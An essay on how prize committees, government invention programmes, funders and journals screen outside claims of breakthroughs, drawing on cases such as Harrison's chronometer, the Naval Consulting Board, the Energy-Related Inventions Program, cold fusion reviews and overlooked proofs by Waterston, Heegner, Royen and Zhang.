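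A navigator who knows the time at home can compare it with local time and calculate longitude, since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour. John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, set out to build a clock that would keep time at sea. Many astronomers favoured the lunar-distance method, which uses the Moon's position among the stars as a clock and requires long calculations. The Board was supportive at first and gave Harrison grants from 1737 onwards, though he had no university education and took decades to finish.

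In 1761 Harrison's son William took his father's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, to Jamaica. The law allowed an error of half a degree of longitude, which corresponds to two minutes of time. After allowing for its usual rate of gain or loss, the watch was wrong by about five seconds after 81 days. The Board asked for another trial, partly because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764 the error was about 39 seconds, a third of the legal limit.

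Parliament then changed the terms. Under an act of 1765, Harrison would get half the reward for explaining how the watch worked and the other half only after showing that other people could make watches like it. He received the first half that year. Nevil Maskelyne, who had promoted the lunar-distance method and helped assess the Barbados trial, became Astronomer Royal in 1765, which gave him a seat on the Board. He tested the watch at Greenwich in 1766 and 1767 and reported that it could not be relied on for a six-week voyage to the West Indies. Harrison accused him of bias. Parliament gave Harrison another £8,750 in 1773, after he had won the support of George III. He was 80, and more than eleven years had passed since the trial in Jamaica.

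The Board could reasonably argue that one watch, which a brilliant craftsman had spent years building, was of limited use to a navy with hundreds of ships, and that "practicable and useful" could well mean that others had to be able to copy it. Larcum Kendall did copy it, and his watch performed very well on James Cook's voyage of 1772 to 1775. But if copying was a condition, the Board should have said so before the first trial. Harrison met one standard and then faced another, and Maskelyne, one of his judges, had a professional interest in a competing method. Historians disagree about how far Maskelyne's preference for that method affected his conduct. Clear terms and a neutral tester would have made that question unimportant.

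The Clay Institute's rules leave it open to similar complaints. They let the Institute change the conditions whenever it likes, and they don't bar people who have worked on a rival approach from the special committee. If someone produced a verified proof and the Institute then added a requirement that humans understand it, the change would look to that person much like the act of 1765. But the Institute requires acceptance from mathematicians worldwide before its committee meets, so a single rival couldn't block a solution as easily as a member of the Board could.

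### When a decision cannot wait two years

A delay costs more when people need to use the result. Suppose that a claim has a probability *q* of being sound, that using it would bring a benefit *B* each month if it is sound, and that relying on it would cause damage *D* if it is not. If a wait of *T* months would reveal the truth, the wait is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × D > q × B × T

The left side is the expected damage that waiting prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit it gives up. For a prize, *B* is close to zero, so a two-year wait gives up little. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being sound, a benefit of 1 unit a month and possible damage of 100 units. Waiting prevents an expected loss of 10 units and gives up 0.9 units a month, so it is worthwhile for about eleven months. A two-year wait would give up 21.6 units to prevent a loss of 10. If the possible damage were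 1,000 units, two years would be well worthwhile, and some damage is so severe or irreversible that no likely benefit would justify going ahead.

Waiting for general acceptance shows whether a claim is true only if somebody checks it. Kleiner, Lott, Morgan and Tian worked through Perelman's proof. A claim that nobody examines is no better established after two years than when it arrived, so an office that can't count on volunteers would have to pay people to examine claims.

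A claim about a particular AI model can also go out of date while the office waits. The developer may replace the model before two years are up, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Meanwhile the developer will be using some other safety method, possibly a worse one. A fair assessment therefore compares the claimed solution with what people will do in the meantime, rather than assuming that nothing happens until the experts agree.

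An office can accept a claim in part instead of staying silent until it can accept it in full. Parliament paid Harrison half the money once he had explained the watch and kept the rest until others could make it. Those terms would have been a sensible way to act on good but incomplete evidence if Parliament had set them in 1714. An office could similarly allow a method for a limited use where failure would do little damage, and state in advance which results would lead it to widen or end that permission.

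## Open calls and disputed claims: government programmes and funders

The Clay Institute refuses submissions because it expects to hear about any good solution anyway. Two US government programmes instead invited ideas from anyone: the Naval Consulting Board during the First World War, and the Energy-Related Inventions Program from 1975 to 1997.

### The Naval Consulting Board

In July 1915, two months after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Thomas Edison to head a board of civilian inventors and engineers. Eleven engineering and scientific societies each chose two members. The Navy's bureaus had too much routine work to give the public's ideas proper attention, so the board gradually took over reviewing them.

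Scott's official history, *Naval Consulting Board of the United States* (1920), describes how the Board screened the letters it received. Junior examiners read each letter first and forwarded anything with the slightest merit to senior examiners, who sent the best ideas to the Board's expert committees. Each committee member wrote comments, and the chairman could then ask the Board for money for an experiment. The office had three junior and five senior examiners, and on its busiest day in 1917 it handled about 600 letters. If the three junior examiners shared those equally over eight hours, they had less than two and a half minutes for each.

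The public sent about 110,000 suggestions to the Board and the Navy Department. About 110 reached a committee, and one went into production, though the Board developed several others that the Navy might have used later.

The National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness* gives the total as approximately 11,000, probably because a zero was left out. That figure must be wrong, because Scott gives 110,000 several times and breaks down by subject some 30,000 suggestions that the staff had indexed. The figure of 110 is also uncertain, because Scott says that nobody kept statistics on referrals and that the staff estimated them at no more than one in a thousand. Someone may have divided 110,000 by 1,000.

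The US Army's inventions section found 25 ideas of value among 25,000, the same suspiciously round proportion. France's inventions office did better. It received 35,313 proposals from late 1915 to the armistice, and its staff worked out 781 of them (2.2%) in detail and sent them to technical bureaus. Scott credits France's large standing army and munitions factories, which had given more people relevant experience. But the French office also had facilities for study and experiment, while the Board had no laboratory of its own. Some ideas that the French developed might have looked worthless to an examiner who could only read about them.

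### What the public sent

Scott estimated from a sample that about 75% of the letters were amateur attempts by people who knew only some of the facts and had done no experiments. Another 16% described devices that were old or no better than existing ones, 7% were impractical, and only about 1% seemed to come from "crazy persons". Many people wanted to stop torpedoes before they reached the ship, not knowing that many torpedoes exploded when stopped. Wartime censorship made this ignorance hard to avoid, since most inventors relied on newspapers. The examiners learned to expect a rush of proposals for nets and protective plates a few days after each widely reported sinking.

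At first the Board gave inventors specific reasons for rejecting their ideas. It stopped because so many wrote back to argue, much as the Paris Academy had given up on the circle squarers. Inventors who visited the office were easier to convince, and many laughed and left once an examiner explained the problem. In a conversation, the examiner can find out what the inventor has misunderstood, but an office that receives hundreds of letters a day can't talk to every inventor.

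The Board responded differently to people with perpetual-motion machines, asking them for a working model, as the patent office does. None of them produced one. It once sent a man 90 miles to see a counterweighted flywheel whose inventor claimed a 15% energy saving. After a slight push, the wheel stopped about five degrees short of a full turn, and the inventor wanted somebody else to work out how to make it complete the turn. He refused the Board's written request for a working model, saying he did not submit them.

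The Board also tried to improve ideas before people sent them. In July 1917 it published a bulletin on the submarine problem, and in 1918 it helped to distribute two more, on submarines and aeroplanes. Scott reports that the bulletins reduced the number of worthless suggestions and slightly raised the average quality of the rest. He gives no counts, and public interest may have been fading anyway, so his report is weak evidence that the bulletins worked. The effect is plausible, though, because one bulletin could correct the same mistake for thousands of people. The bulletins also placed no burden on inventors with sound ideas, unlike requiring a sponsor's letter or limiting attempts.

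The only suggestion that went into production was on a subject the Board had not yet asked about, which shows the limits of asking for solutions to listed problems. In January 1918 W. Guy Ruggles proposed a machine for training pilots to keep their sense of balance. The student sat inside three nested rings that electric motors could turn in any direction, so he could practise spins and dives on the ground. Most of the public's ideas were about submarines and ships, and the Board did not issue its aeroplane bulletin until seven months after Ruggles's proposal. Ruggles had already failed to persuade many other people that his idea was worth an experiment. The Board made its secretary, Thomas Robins, a committee of one with power to develop it.

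### Examiners who expect to say no

Scott noticed that everyone who examined the public's inventions, civilian or officer, "soon got into a negative frame of mind". He could not tell whether this was because people are naturally conservative or because the poor material had worn the examiners down. Examiners also had their own lists of promising projects they had no time for, so an outsider's idea had to be extraordinary to displace one.

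This habit is hard to detect because good suggestions are rare. If one suggestion in a thousand deserves a committee's attention, an examiner who rejects everything is right 99.9% of the time, even though *s*, the share of sound claims that pass, is zero. A careful examiner who forwards the good suggestion along with ten bad ones looks worse by this measure.

Scott suggested that separate staff grade inventions without deciding whether the Navy could use them. They would pass the best material to people who had "retained an optimistic expectation of finding something of value". He also wanted examiners to have enough time to follow up an idea in their imagination, since even an absurd one might lead to something useful. For a suggestion box within the Navy, he proposed replacing each name with a number, so that examiners would not know whether an idea came from a commanding officer or a sailor.

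He reports no trial of these proposals. Separate grading would protect the second group of readers, but the graders would still have to read everything and would probably become just as negative. Rotating people between the two jobs might help more. Numbers would hide a sailor's rank from an examiner, but they would be less effective for letters from the public, because spelling and vocabulary reveal a lot about a writer. Someone could retype or summarise the letters first, but that takes time, and a careless summary could leave out the one good detail.

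### The Energy-Related Inventions Program

Congress created the Energy-Related Inventions Program under a 1974 law to help individual inventors and small companies with ideas for saving or producing energy, excluding nuclear energy. Anyone could send in an invention at any stage of development for a free, confidential evaluation. The National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), which later tested Joseph Newman's machine, evaluated the inventions and recommended the best ones to the Department of Energy, which decided whether to award grants.

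The figures for the whole period come from NIST's 1998 press release, *Energy Department to Evaluate Promising Energy Technologies After 22 Years Of Services*. The grounds for refusal in the table also draw on *A Comparison Group Analysis of DOE's Energy-Related Inventions Program*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory evaluation by Brown, Curlee and colleagues (1993).

| Stage | Number that passed | Share of all requests | Main grounds for refusal |
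|---|---|---|---|
| Request received | 33,430 | 100% | |
| Initial check of the description | 15,948 | 48% | Too little detail, an obvious technical flaw, no connection with energy, or only a plan to invent something |
| First-stage review | 1,709 | 5.1% | Most often, no advantage over competing products |
| Second-stage review | 741 | 2.2% | Not competitive, not technically feasible, or not practical |

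In the first stage, experts read the description one after another and wrote brief comments, so the first expert could point out questions for the second. The second stage was a detailed analysis, during which the evaluator could contact the inventor to clear up misunderstandings. This follows the cost rule, since only one request in 20 reached the expensive second stage.

*The Energy-Related Inventions Program* (Braid, Brown and colleagues, 1996) reports that half the programme's budget went on evaluation. The programme had received $124 million in appropriations through 1994, and inventors had submitted about 31,000 ideas. Evaluation therefore cost roughly $2,000 per submission, or $100,000 per invention recommended. The average grant was about the same size, so cheaper screening could have freed money for many more grants.

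Unlike the Naval Consulting Board, the programme told inventors why it had rejected their inventions. They could correct the problem and return to the stage where they had failed. *Evaluation of the Energy-Related Inventions Program* (Brown, Morell and colleagues, 1987) found that about 15% of the inventions recommended to the Department had been rejected before. Some of these inventors had improved their designs, and others may have explained them better or corrected a reviewer's mistake. The programme would have lost these inventions if a first rejection had been final.

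### How many inventions reached the market

By the end of 1990, at least 109 (22%) of the 486 inventions recommended up to October 1989 had reached the market, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Energy-Related Inventions Program*. By the end of 1994, at least 144 of 609 (24%) had done so, according to Braid and colleagues.

The 1998 press release gives a much higher number, "over 500" recommended inventions that received support and reached the marketplace, with more than $1 billion in sales. For that to be true, more than 350 inventions would have had to reach the market in little more than three years, after only 144 had done so in nearly two decades. The release probably combined two different groups. About 78% of recommended inventions received grants, which would be nearly 580 of the final 741, so "over 500" is a reasonable figure for those that received support. The sales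 figure matches what Braid and colleagues had reported for the inventions on the market, $961 million plus $88 million from spin-off products. At a rate of 24%, about 180 of the 741 would have reached the market.

Even the lower figures do not show how much the programme achieved. Of the 109 inventions on the market by 1990, 29 had made their first sale before the inventor applied or in the same year. Three of the other 80 accounted for more than 40% of that group's sales. Oak Ridge reports a return of 20 to 1 by comparing sales with grants, but sales are not profits, and some of these products would have sold without a grant.

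Sales also don't measure whether a scientific claim is true. The successes included a cheap solar heater for swimming pools and a better packing ring for steam turbines, neither of which required new physics. An inventor could discover a real effect that nobody would pay for, or sell a useful device while believing a false theory about how it works. The programme's record is therefore good evidence about how to find useful products among thousands of submissions, but weak evidence about how to recognise a breakthrough.

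### Successful inventors and their credentials

The 1987 study covered 204 recommended inventions and counted one as successful if it had earned at least $50,000 in sales in any year from 1980 to 1984, or $5,000 in royalties over the whole period. The successful inventors had less formal education and fewer patents than the unsuccessful ones. Of the successful inventors, 8% held 11 or more US patents, compared with 26% of the unsuccessful inventors. The successful inventors were also more likely to have worked in small firms and started new businesses. Brown and colleagues suggest that inventors with many patents may care more about the technical side of their work than about selling it.

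The study included only applicants who had already passed the reviews, so it does not show that applicants without degrees were right more often. If reviewers were harder on applicants without degrees, those who passed would have had better inventions on average and would have done better later, even if education itself made no difference. The study does show that preferring highly educated applicants with many patents would have been a poor way to choose among the inventions that passed. About 29% of the inventors had no college degree.

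### What happened to the rejected inventions

In 1992 Oak Ridge surveyed 179 applicants whom the programme had turned down because their inventions would save or produce too little energy. NIST had judged these inventions technically sound and commercially competitive, and referred the applicants to other government programmes. Of the 79 who replied, 55 had made no sales by the year they applied, and only four of those 55 (7%) had made any by the end of 1991. The comparable figure for recommended inventions was 18%, over a period one year shorter.

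David Boyle's invention, an adhesive-soaked yarn for caulking awkward cracks, accounted for 99% of the four inventors' sales. He sold about $905,000 worth, mostly through mail-order catalogues. Another inventor sold a meter that showed what an appliance cost to run. After a reviewer criticised it for assuming a fixed electricity price, he let users set the price. He sold only a few, mostly to friends and neighbours.

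The comparison may overstate the benefit of a grant, because inventions that save more energy may also be easier to sell. More importantly, it doesn't show whether reviewers wrongly rejected inventions on technical grounds. Data on the roughly 700 inventions that passed the first review but failed the second could have shown this. Brown and colleagues point out that experts' ratings are often so inconsistent that these inventions may have been no worse than the ones NIST recommended. The 1987 study had already proposed them as a comparison group.

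Oak Ridge decided not to contact these inventors because more than 40% had appealed and many had protested for years, so a questionnaire might have led them to ask NIST to reopen their cases. The evaluators called this the "fatal flaw" of surveying them. Such requests would have been a real burden on a small office, but leaving these inventors out meant that nobody checked the decisions most likely to be wrong. An office could avoid much of the problem by checking public records of patents and sales instead of writing to the inventors, or by telling all applicants at the start that it may survey them later and that a survey does not reopen a case.

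### Cold fusion and the reviews of 1989 and 2004

Both programmes dealt with thousands of small claims. A funder may also face a single large claim that experts reject and a determined minority keeps defending. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a laboratory cell. They used a palladium electrode to run a current through heavy water. Palladium absorbs deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water. The chemists said the cell produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

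A nuclear reaction releases at least a million times as much energy as a chemical one, so even a small effect could have become an important source of power (Greco 2021, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*).

Known physics also offered a quick test that could refute the claim. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, in roughly equal proportions. The first reaction releases 3.27 million electronvolts and the second 4.03 million. Producing one watt of heat this way would take about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, which would release more than 800 billion neutrons a second, a dangerous dose for anyone nearby. Experimenters found nothing close to this. Supporters answered that the palladium must allow a different reaction, which turns deuterium into helium-4 and heat without the usual radiation. This reply protected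 the claim from the neutron test, but the claim now required an unknown nuclear process as well as unexplained heat.

Energy Secretary James Watkins ordered a review of cold fusion in April 1989. A draft report by 22 scientists from outside the government found the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The panel's final report that November, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), advised against special funds or research centres. The panel still thought some puzzling questions deserved more research, as the Los Angeles Times' *No to Cold Fusion Funding* reported. Staff at the Department of Energy (1990) agreed with the panel's main recommendations in an internal memo.

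Utah's legislature set aside $5 million for cold fusion within weeks of the announcement, without waiting for the panel. Most of the money went to a new National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991 without a demonstration that convinced other scientists.

In late 2003 a group of researchers asked the Department of Energy to review cold fusion again. Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion* quotes James Decker, a senior official, who thought there might be "some interesting science" and wanted to settle that before considering applications. Eighteen scientists reviewed the evidence. Two-thirds did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions convincing, but almost all thought that some aspects merited further research, according to Resilience's *Evidence on Cold Fusion Remains Inconclusive, New Review Finds* (2004). Many complained that experiments were poorly designed and documented.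 The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) concluded that instruments for measuring heat had improved considerably since 1989, but that the reviewers' conclusions were similar to those of the first panel.

Fifteen years of waiting had therefore settled very little. The 2004 reviewers read the proponents' evidence and some of them met the proponents, but they did no experiments. In Newman's case, experts' opinions had also failed to end the argument, until the Bureau's measurements ended it. Both cold fusion reviews left researchers free to apply for ordinary grants. This was fair in principle, but most of the reviewers judging their proposals considered the subject discredited, and the researchers received little money.

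### Paying for replication

From 2015 Google spent about $10 million on a search for cold fusion by about 30 researchers at universities and laboratories in North America, who had no stake in the original claim. They wanted to find a "reference experiment", a procedure that would produce the effect reliably enough for other laboratories to repeat it. They loaded palladium with deuterium, heated metal powders in hydrogen and fired deuterium ions at metal targets. In 2019 the chemist Curtis Berlinguette and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion.

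The result did not fully rule out the effect. Supporters say that it appears only when palladium contains a very high concentration of deuterium, which the team found hard to reach and maintain. But the team developed better instruments and learned more about metals that absorb hydrogen. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported bombarding palladium with deuterium ions and finding that the rate of ordinary fusion rose by about 15% when they used an electric current to force extra deuterium into the metal. They measured the increase by counting neutrons. The device used about 15 watts and produced roughly a billionth of a watt from fusion, so the result does not support the 1989 claim, but other laboratories can check it.

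Public funding followed in 2020, when the European Union began supporting two research projects on heat from hydrogen and metals. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, held the workshop where Greco spoke in 2021 and announced $10 million for eight projects in 2023. It asked for experiments that tested definite hypotheses and could produce evidence good enough for a leading scientific journal. This is a better criterion than Utah's because the researchers have to convince people outside their own group. It could still discourage work that finds nothing, since leading journals prefer positive results. A funder should therefore require the teams to publish their results, whether positive or negative.

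### What a failed replication is worth

A funder learns more from a failed replication when the experiment had a high probability, *d*, of detecting a real effect. If the experiment never gives a false positive, a failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − *d*. With *d* at 80%, one failure divides the odds by five, and three independent failures divide them by 125. With *d* at 10%, three independent failures still leave the odds at 73% of their original value.

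Under the cost rule, a replication is worth paying for when *d* × *q* × V is greater than C. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new source of energy would be worth $100 billion and a replication costs $10 million. The claim's chance of being true must then be more than 1 in 8,000 if *d* is 80%, or more than 1 in 1,000 if *d* is 10%.

Both thresholds are so low that almost any claim can pass if its author promises enough. A funder that applied the rule once per claim, without lowering *q* after each failure, could keep paying indefinitely. Claimants can also weaken the test by saying afterwards that the metal was impure or the concentration too low. Sometimes they are right, but each such explanation implies that *d* was lower than the funder thought.

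The funder can raise *d* by agreeing the terms of the test with the claimant beforehand, as with a machine like Newman's. It can then start by paying for a short trial to see whether an independent laboratory can create the agreed conditions. Google's team found that creating the conditions was the hard part with palladium. A claimant who cannot say where or when the effect should appear may still be right, but the funder does not yet have an experiment to fund.

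## Measuring and reducing the loss of good outside work

Most institutions, like the energy programme, do not know how much good work they have rejected. They have stories about neglected work that turned out to be right, and these at least show where a sound claim can be overlooked.

### Four cases

In 1845 John James Waterston, a Scottish naval instructor in Bombay, sent the Royal Society in London a paper that treated a gas as a cloud of tiny elastic particles in motion. James Clerk Maxwell became famous for a similar theory more than a decade later. *Every cloud* (Bushell, 2023) follows Waterston's paper through the Society's archive. Only Fellows could present work, so Waterston needed a sponsor, and his former employer Francis Beaufort agreed. The paper then failed at refereeing. One referee, John Lubbock, called it "nothing but nonsense". The other, Baden Powell, acknowledged Waterston's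 mathematical skill but rejected his starting hypothesis, at a time when many scientists doubted that atoms existed.

The Society printed only a short abstract, which gave readers little idea of what the paper contained. When Waterston wanted to submit the manuscript elsewhere, the Society refused to return it and offered him a copy only at his own expense. The scientist John Herschel noted on a version of Waterston's *On the physics of media* that he could not send his reply because Waterston had given no address except "London". Lord Rayleigh, a physicist, found the manuscript in the Society's library and had it printed in 1892, nine years after Waterston disappeared. MacTutor's *Errors of the Royal Society* quotes Rayleigh's estimate that the delay had probably held the subject back by ten or fifteen years. Rayleigh also advised young authors to win recognition with modest, easily judged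 work first, but this does little to explain Waterston's case, because he had already published a couple of papers.

In 1952 a journal published Kurt Heegner's solution to a problem from 1801, but readers rejected it. The problem concerned number systems that include the square root of a negative number. Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured, in effect, that only nine such systems have the unique factorisation into primes that ordinary whole numbers have, and Heegner proved that there is no tenth. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, describes him as a fine mathematician with a low-grade school post in East Berlin, who wrote in an "amateurish and rather mystical style". Heegner relied on a textbook by Heinrich Weber, and nobody in 1952 knew it well enough to follow his proof.

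Mathematicians commonly said that Heegner's proof depended on one of Weber's unproved conjectures. *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (Stark, 2007) calls this "absolutely false", since Heegner used the conjecture only in other parts of the paper. Stark came across the paper in 1963 as a doctoral student, and a conference that year reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. Birch had heard the same when he first saw the paper in 1966. By the end of 1967, two years after Heegner's death, he had read Weber's book and confirmed the proof. Lipton and Regan repeat the common view that Stark's own proof is essentially Heegner's, but Stark disputes this and says the two papers merely arrive at the same equations.

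In July 2014, Thomas Royen, a 67-year-old retired statistician in Germany, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which experts had tried to prove for decades. The inequality means that if darts scatter around the centre of a target in a bell curve, and two symmetrical shapes without dents share that centre, a dart's chance of hitting both shapes is at least the product of its chances of hitting each. Royen's proof was a few pages long, and a graduate student could follow it. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017), Donald Richards, who had worked on the problem for 30 years, knew instantly that the proof was right.

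Most other experts did not read Royen's proof. Bo'az Klartag received it with two other claimed proofs in one email in 2015, found a mistake in one of the others, and set the rest aside for lack of time. Royen had typed the paper in Microsoft Word, which few mathematicians use, and published it in an obscure journal that listed him as an editor. StatsChat's *Briefly* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, calls signs like these "genuinely reasonable filters" that happened to fail here. News of the proof began to spread only after Rafał Latała and his student Dariusz Matlak reorganised it in a December 2015 paper.

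The signs were somewhat informative, but readers gave too little weight to how long a proof takes to check. A short, elementary proof is worth reading even if it is very probably wrong, because an expert can reach a verdict in an hour or two. Klartag's batch also shows how a sound claim can be lost when it is grouped with a flawed one. The mistake he found was a reason to reject one proof, but the other two still deserved separate decisions.

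In April 2013, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. *Prime Gap*, a magazine account, says the editors fast-tracked the paper because it was very clear and showed a total command of current research.

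Yitang Zhang's paper on bounded gaps between primes nearly stalled in review. Friedlander, in *Prime Numbers*, recalls that the editor asked several experts for quick opinions. They all thought the proof might be right but suggested that somebody else check it. Friedlander and his colleague Henryk Iwaniec also refused at first. On 4 May they agreed to check it, and they worked through every line. They reported that the proof was correct on 8 May, 16 days after the editor first saw the paper. The journal accepted a revised version on 21 May, according to The Aperiodical's *"Bounded gaps between primes" by Yitang Zhang now available*. Goldston, in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, still advised a few months of wider examination before anyone treated the result as certain.

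Zhang was only partly an outsider, since he had a university post and wrote like a specialist. Good writing helped his paper through the first screen, but it would help less now that AI models can imitate it. The paper was at greater risk afterwards, when every expert agreed that it deserved a full review but hoped that someone else would do it. An office can avoid this by paying reviewers to take the next claim that passes the first screen.

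These cases don't show how often institutions lose sound work, because they include only papers that someone later revived. Waterston's paper was recovered because Rayleigh found it in the Royal Society's archives, and Heegner's because others were working on the same problem. The cases also leave out the unsound papers that the same people rightly ignored, so we can't use them to count either the sound claims lost or all the claims refused.

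### What happens to rejected papers

Researchers can trace rejected papers more systematically when another journal publishes them. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) studied 1,008 manuscripts that three leading medical journals received in 2003 and 2004, using later citations as a measure of quality. On average the journals chose well. Manuscripts rejected without review later received fewer citations than those rejected after review, and manuscripts with low reviewer scores received fewer than those with high scores. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

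This result is less damning than it sounds, because leading journals reject most of what they receive. A journal that rejected 90% of its manuscripts at random would reject all of the top 14 about 23% of the time. The result therefore suggests that editors are poor at recognising exceptional papers, but not necessarily that they are biased against them. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary for science editors, adds that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

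Other studies give a more favourable picture of the average decision. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by a journal of social simulation and later published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the papers it had accepted. These figures are compatible with Siler's result, because one or two exceptional papers would hardly change an average.

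All such studies miss papers that are never published. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 243 of 331 rejected articles (73%) were later published in other journals, on average about nine months after the articles the journal had accepted. The other 88 might have been worthless, or some of their authors might have given up on good work.

This research is of little use for judging claims to have solved famous problems. Citations measure attention, and for years they would have made Heegner's critics look right. The medical journals were also choosing mostly among competent papers by professional researchers, whereas an office with a base rate of one sound claim in 2,000 is searching through almost entirely unsound ones. A doctor can take a rejected paper to many other journals (the 243 rejected articles came out in 84 different ones), but an outsider with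 a proof of a famous conjecture may get the same reaction everywhere.

### Famous names, newcomers and novelty

The best evidence on how reputation affects peer review comes from an experiment with a single finance paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited 3,299 people to review a manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. They randomly varied which author's name, if any, each person saw. Among reviewers whose invitation named no author, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript showed only Smith's name, 48% when it showed no name, and 65% when it showed only Inoua's.

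The name also affected whether people agreed to review. Huber and colleagues report in a conference abstract that, of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Hiding Inoua's name would have gained him few extra reviewers, but his reviewers would have been much less likely to reject the paper.

Nobody knows the correct verdict on the paper, so Smith's reviewers may have been too lenient or Inoua's too harsh. The effect could also be larger or smaller for another paper or field. A referee who finds a false step in a proof has less room for bias than one who must judge whether a finance paper is interesting. However, the ten-minute decision on whether to read a proof properly depends heavily on impressions, and reputation could easily matter as much there as it did for the finance paper.

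A larger but weaker study found a similar pattern. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading computer science conferences, covering 21,535 articles. Newcomers to a conference contributed a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences had chosen their own policies, so another difference between them could explain some of the gap.

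The evidence that reviewers dislike new ideas is less clear. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined submissions to 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with a paper's novelty. In physics, reviewers favoured papers that were both novel and conventional. More novel papers also received slightly more citations in their first year. Reviewers may be more cautious about novelty in grant proposals, because they can judge the results of a finished paper but not those of work that nobody has done yet. Novelty was also not the whole problem in the historical cases, since Heegner's methods were unfamiliar because they were half a century out of fashion.

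### Outsiders in problem-solving contests

How much the loss of outside work matters depends on how often outsiders have something to offer. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving research problems, most of which their own scientists have failed to solve. Anyone can enter, and the companies judge the entries without knowing who sent them. Entrants solved 49 of the 166 problems in the study. The problems attracted about ten entries each, and 75 entries won prizes, or roughly one in 22.

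Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the entrants and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Each entrant rated the distance between the problem and their own field on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of distance improved the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%. This small effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out entries by teams. Women were also more likely to win, though only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

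Most of these entrants were scientists, though they came from outside the problem's field. About 65% had doctorates, and nearly three quarters of the winners built on solutions that they or others had already developed. The study supports reading a physicist's answer to a chemistry problem. It provides much less evidence about people with no scientific training, though the successful energy inventors also had less formal education than the unsuccessful ones.

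Famous problems resemble InnoCentive's in that the insiders' usual methods have already failed, which makes an unusual approach more valuable. But InnoCentive's companies wrote down what would count as a solution before anyone entered, and their success rate of one in 22 is about 90 times the base rate in the invented office. Open entry takes far less screening work under those conditions.

### Remedies at the screening stage

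Huber and colleagues consider hiding authors' names the minimum for unbiased review. An office could do this easily by having one member of staff keep the names and check the submission history to enforce limits on repeat attempts, while the readers see only the argument. Anonymity fails if the claim is already public under the author's name, and it does not hide everything that puts readers off. Few of Royen's readers knew his name, but they could see that his paper was a Word document and had appeared in an obscure journal. Richards helped him retype it in LaTeX, the usual format in mathematics. An AI model could now do this for every submission, though readers should also have the original, in case the model drops a step or repairs one without marking the change.

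Giving one specific reason for a refusal makes a mistaken refusal easier to correct. The usual objection to Heegner's proof was specific enough to check, and Stark refuted it by tracing where Heegner had used Weber's conjecture. If a referee had sent Heegner that objection in 1952 with a page number, he might have answered it himself. The verdict of "nonsense" gave Waterston nothing specific to answer. The Naval Consulting Board found that giving reasons provokes arguments, but reasons also helped some of the energy inventors succeed on a second attempt. An office can limit the arguments by giving one reason and accepting one reply.

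The reply can serve as an appeal to a different reader. In the invented office with 10,000 claims, the two screens reject 9,971, of which about one is sound. Suppose 500 claimants appeal, including the author of any sound claim, and a new reader spends four hours on each appeal. If this reader is as accurate as the earlier ones and makes mistakes independently of them, about 26 appeals reach full review. The appeals, including the full reviews, then take about 4,100 hours and recover 0.86 of a sound claim on average. That is nearly 4,800 hours per sound claim, about three times as many as the ordinary process takes, but it could still be worthwhile.

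Unrestricted appeals would take too much time. More than 40% of the energy inventors who failed the second review appealed, and at that rate the office would spend about 32,000 hours on appeals. It should therefore hear an appeal only if the claimant answers the stated reason for rejection, which a reader can usually check in minutes. Appeals don't help people who are too discouraged to reply, or sound claims if the second reader has the same blind spot as the first.

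Another remedy is to let a single enthusiastic reader save a claim. Denmark's Villum Foundation has done this by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" in a programme for unconventional research. If three readers independently judge a sound but strange claim, and each has a 30% chance of passing it, a majority will pass it only 22% of the time, but at least one reader will pass it 66% of the time. Unsound claims also pass more often under this rule. If each reader passes 5% of them, a majority passes 0.7%, but at least one reader passes 14%. The ratio s/f falls from about 30 to less than 5, so each reader should have only a few rescues. This rule would have worked in Royen's case if Richards had been one of the readers.

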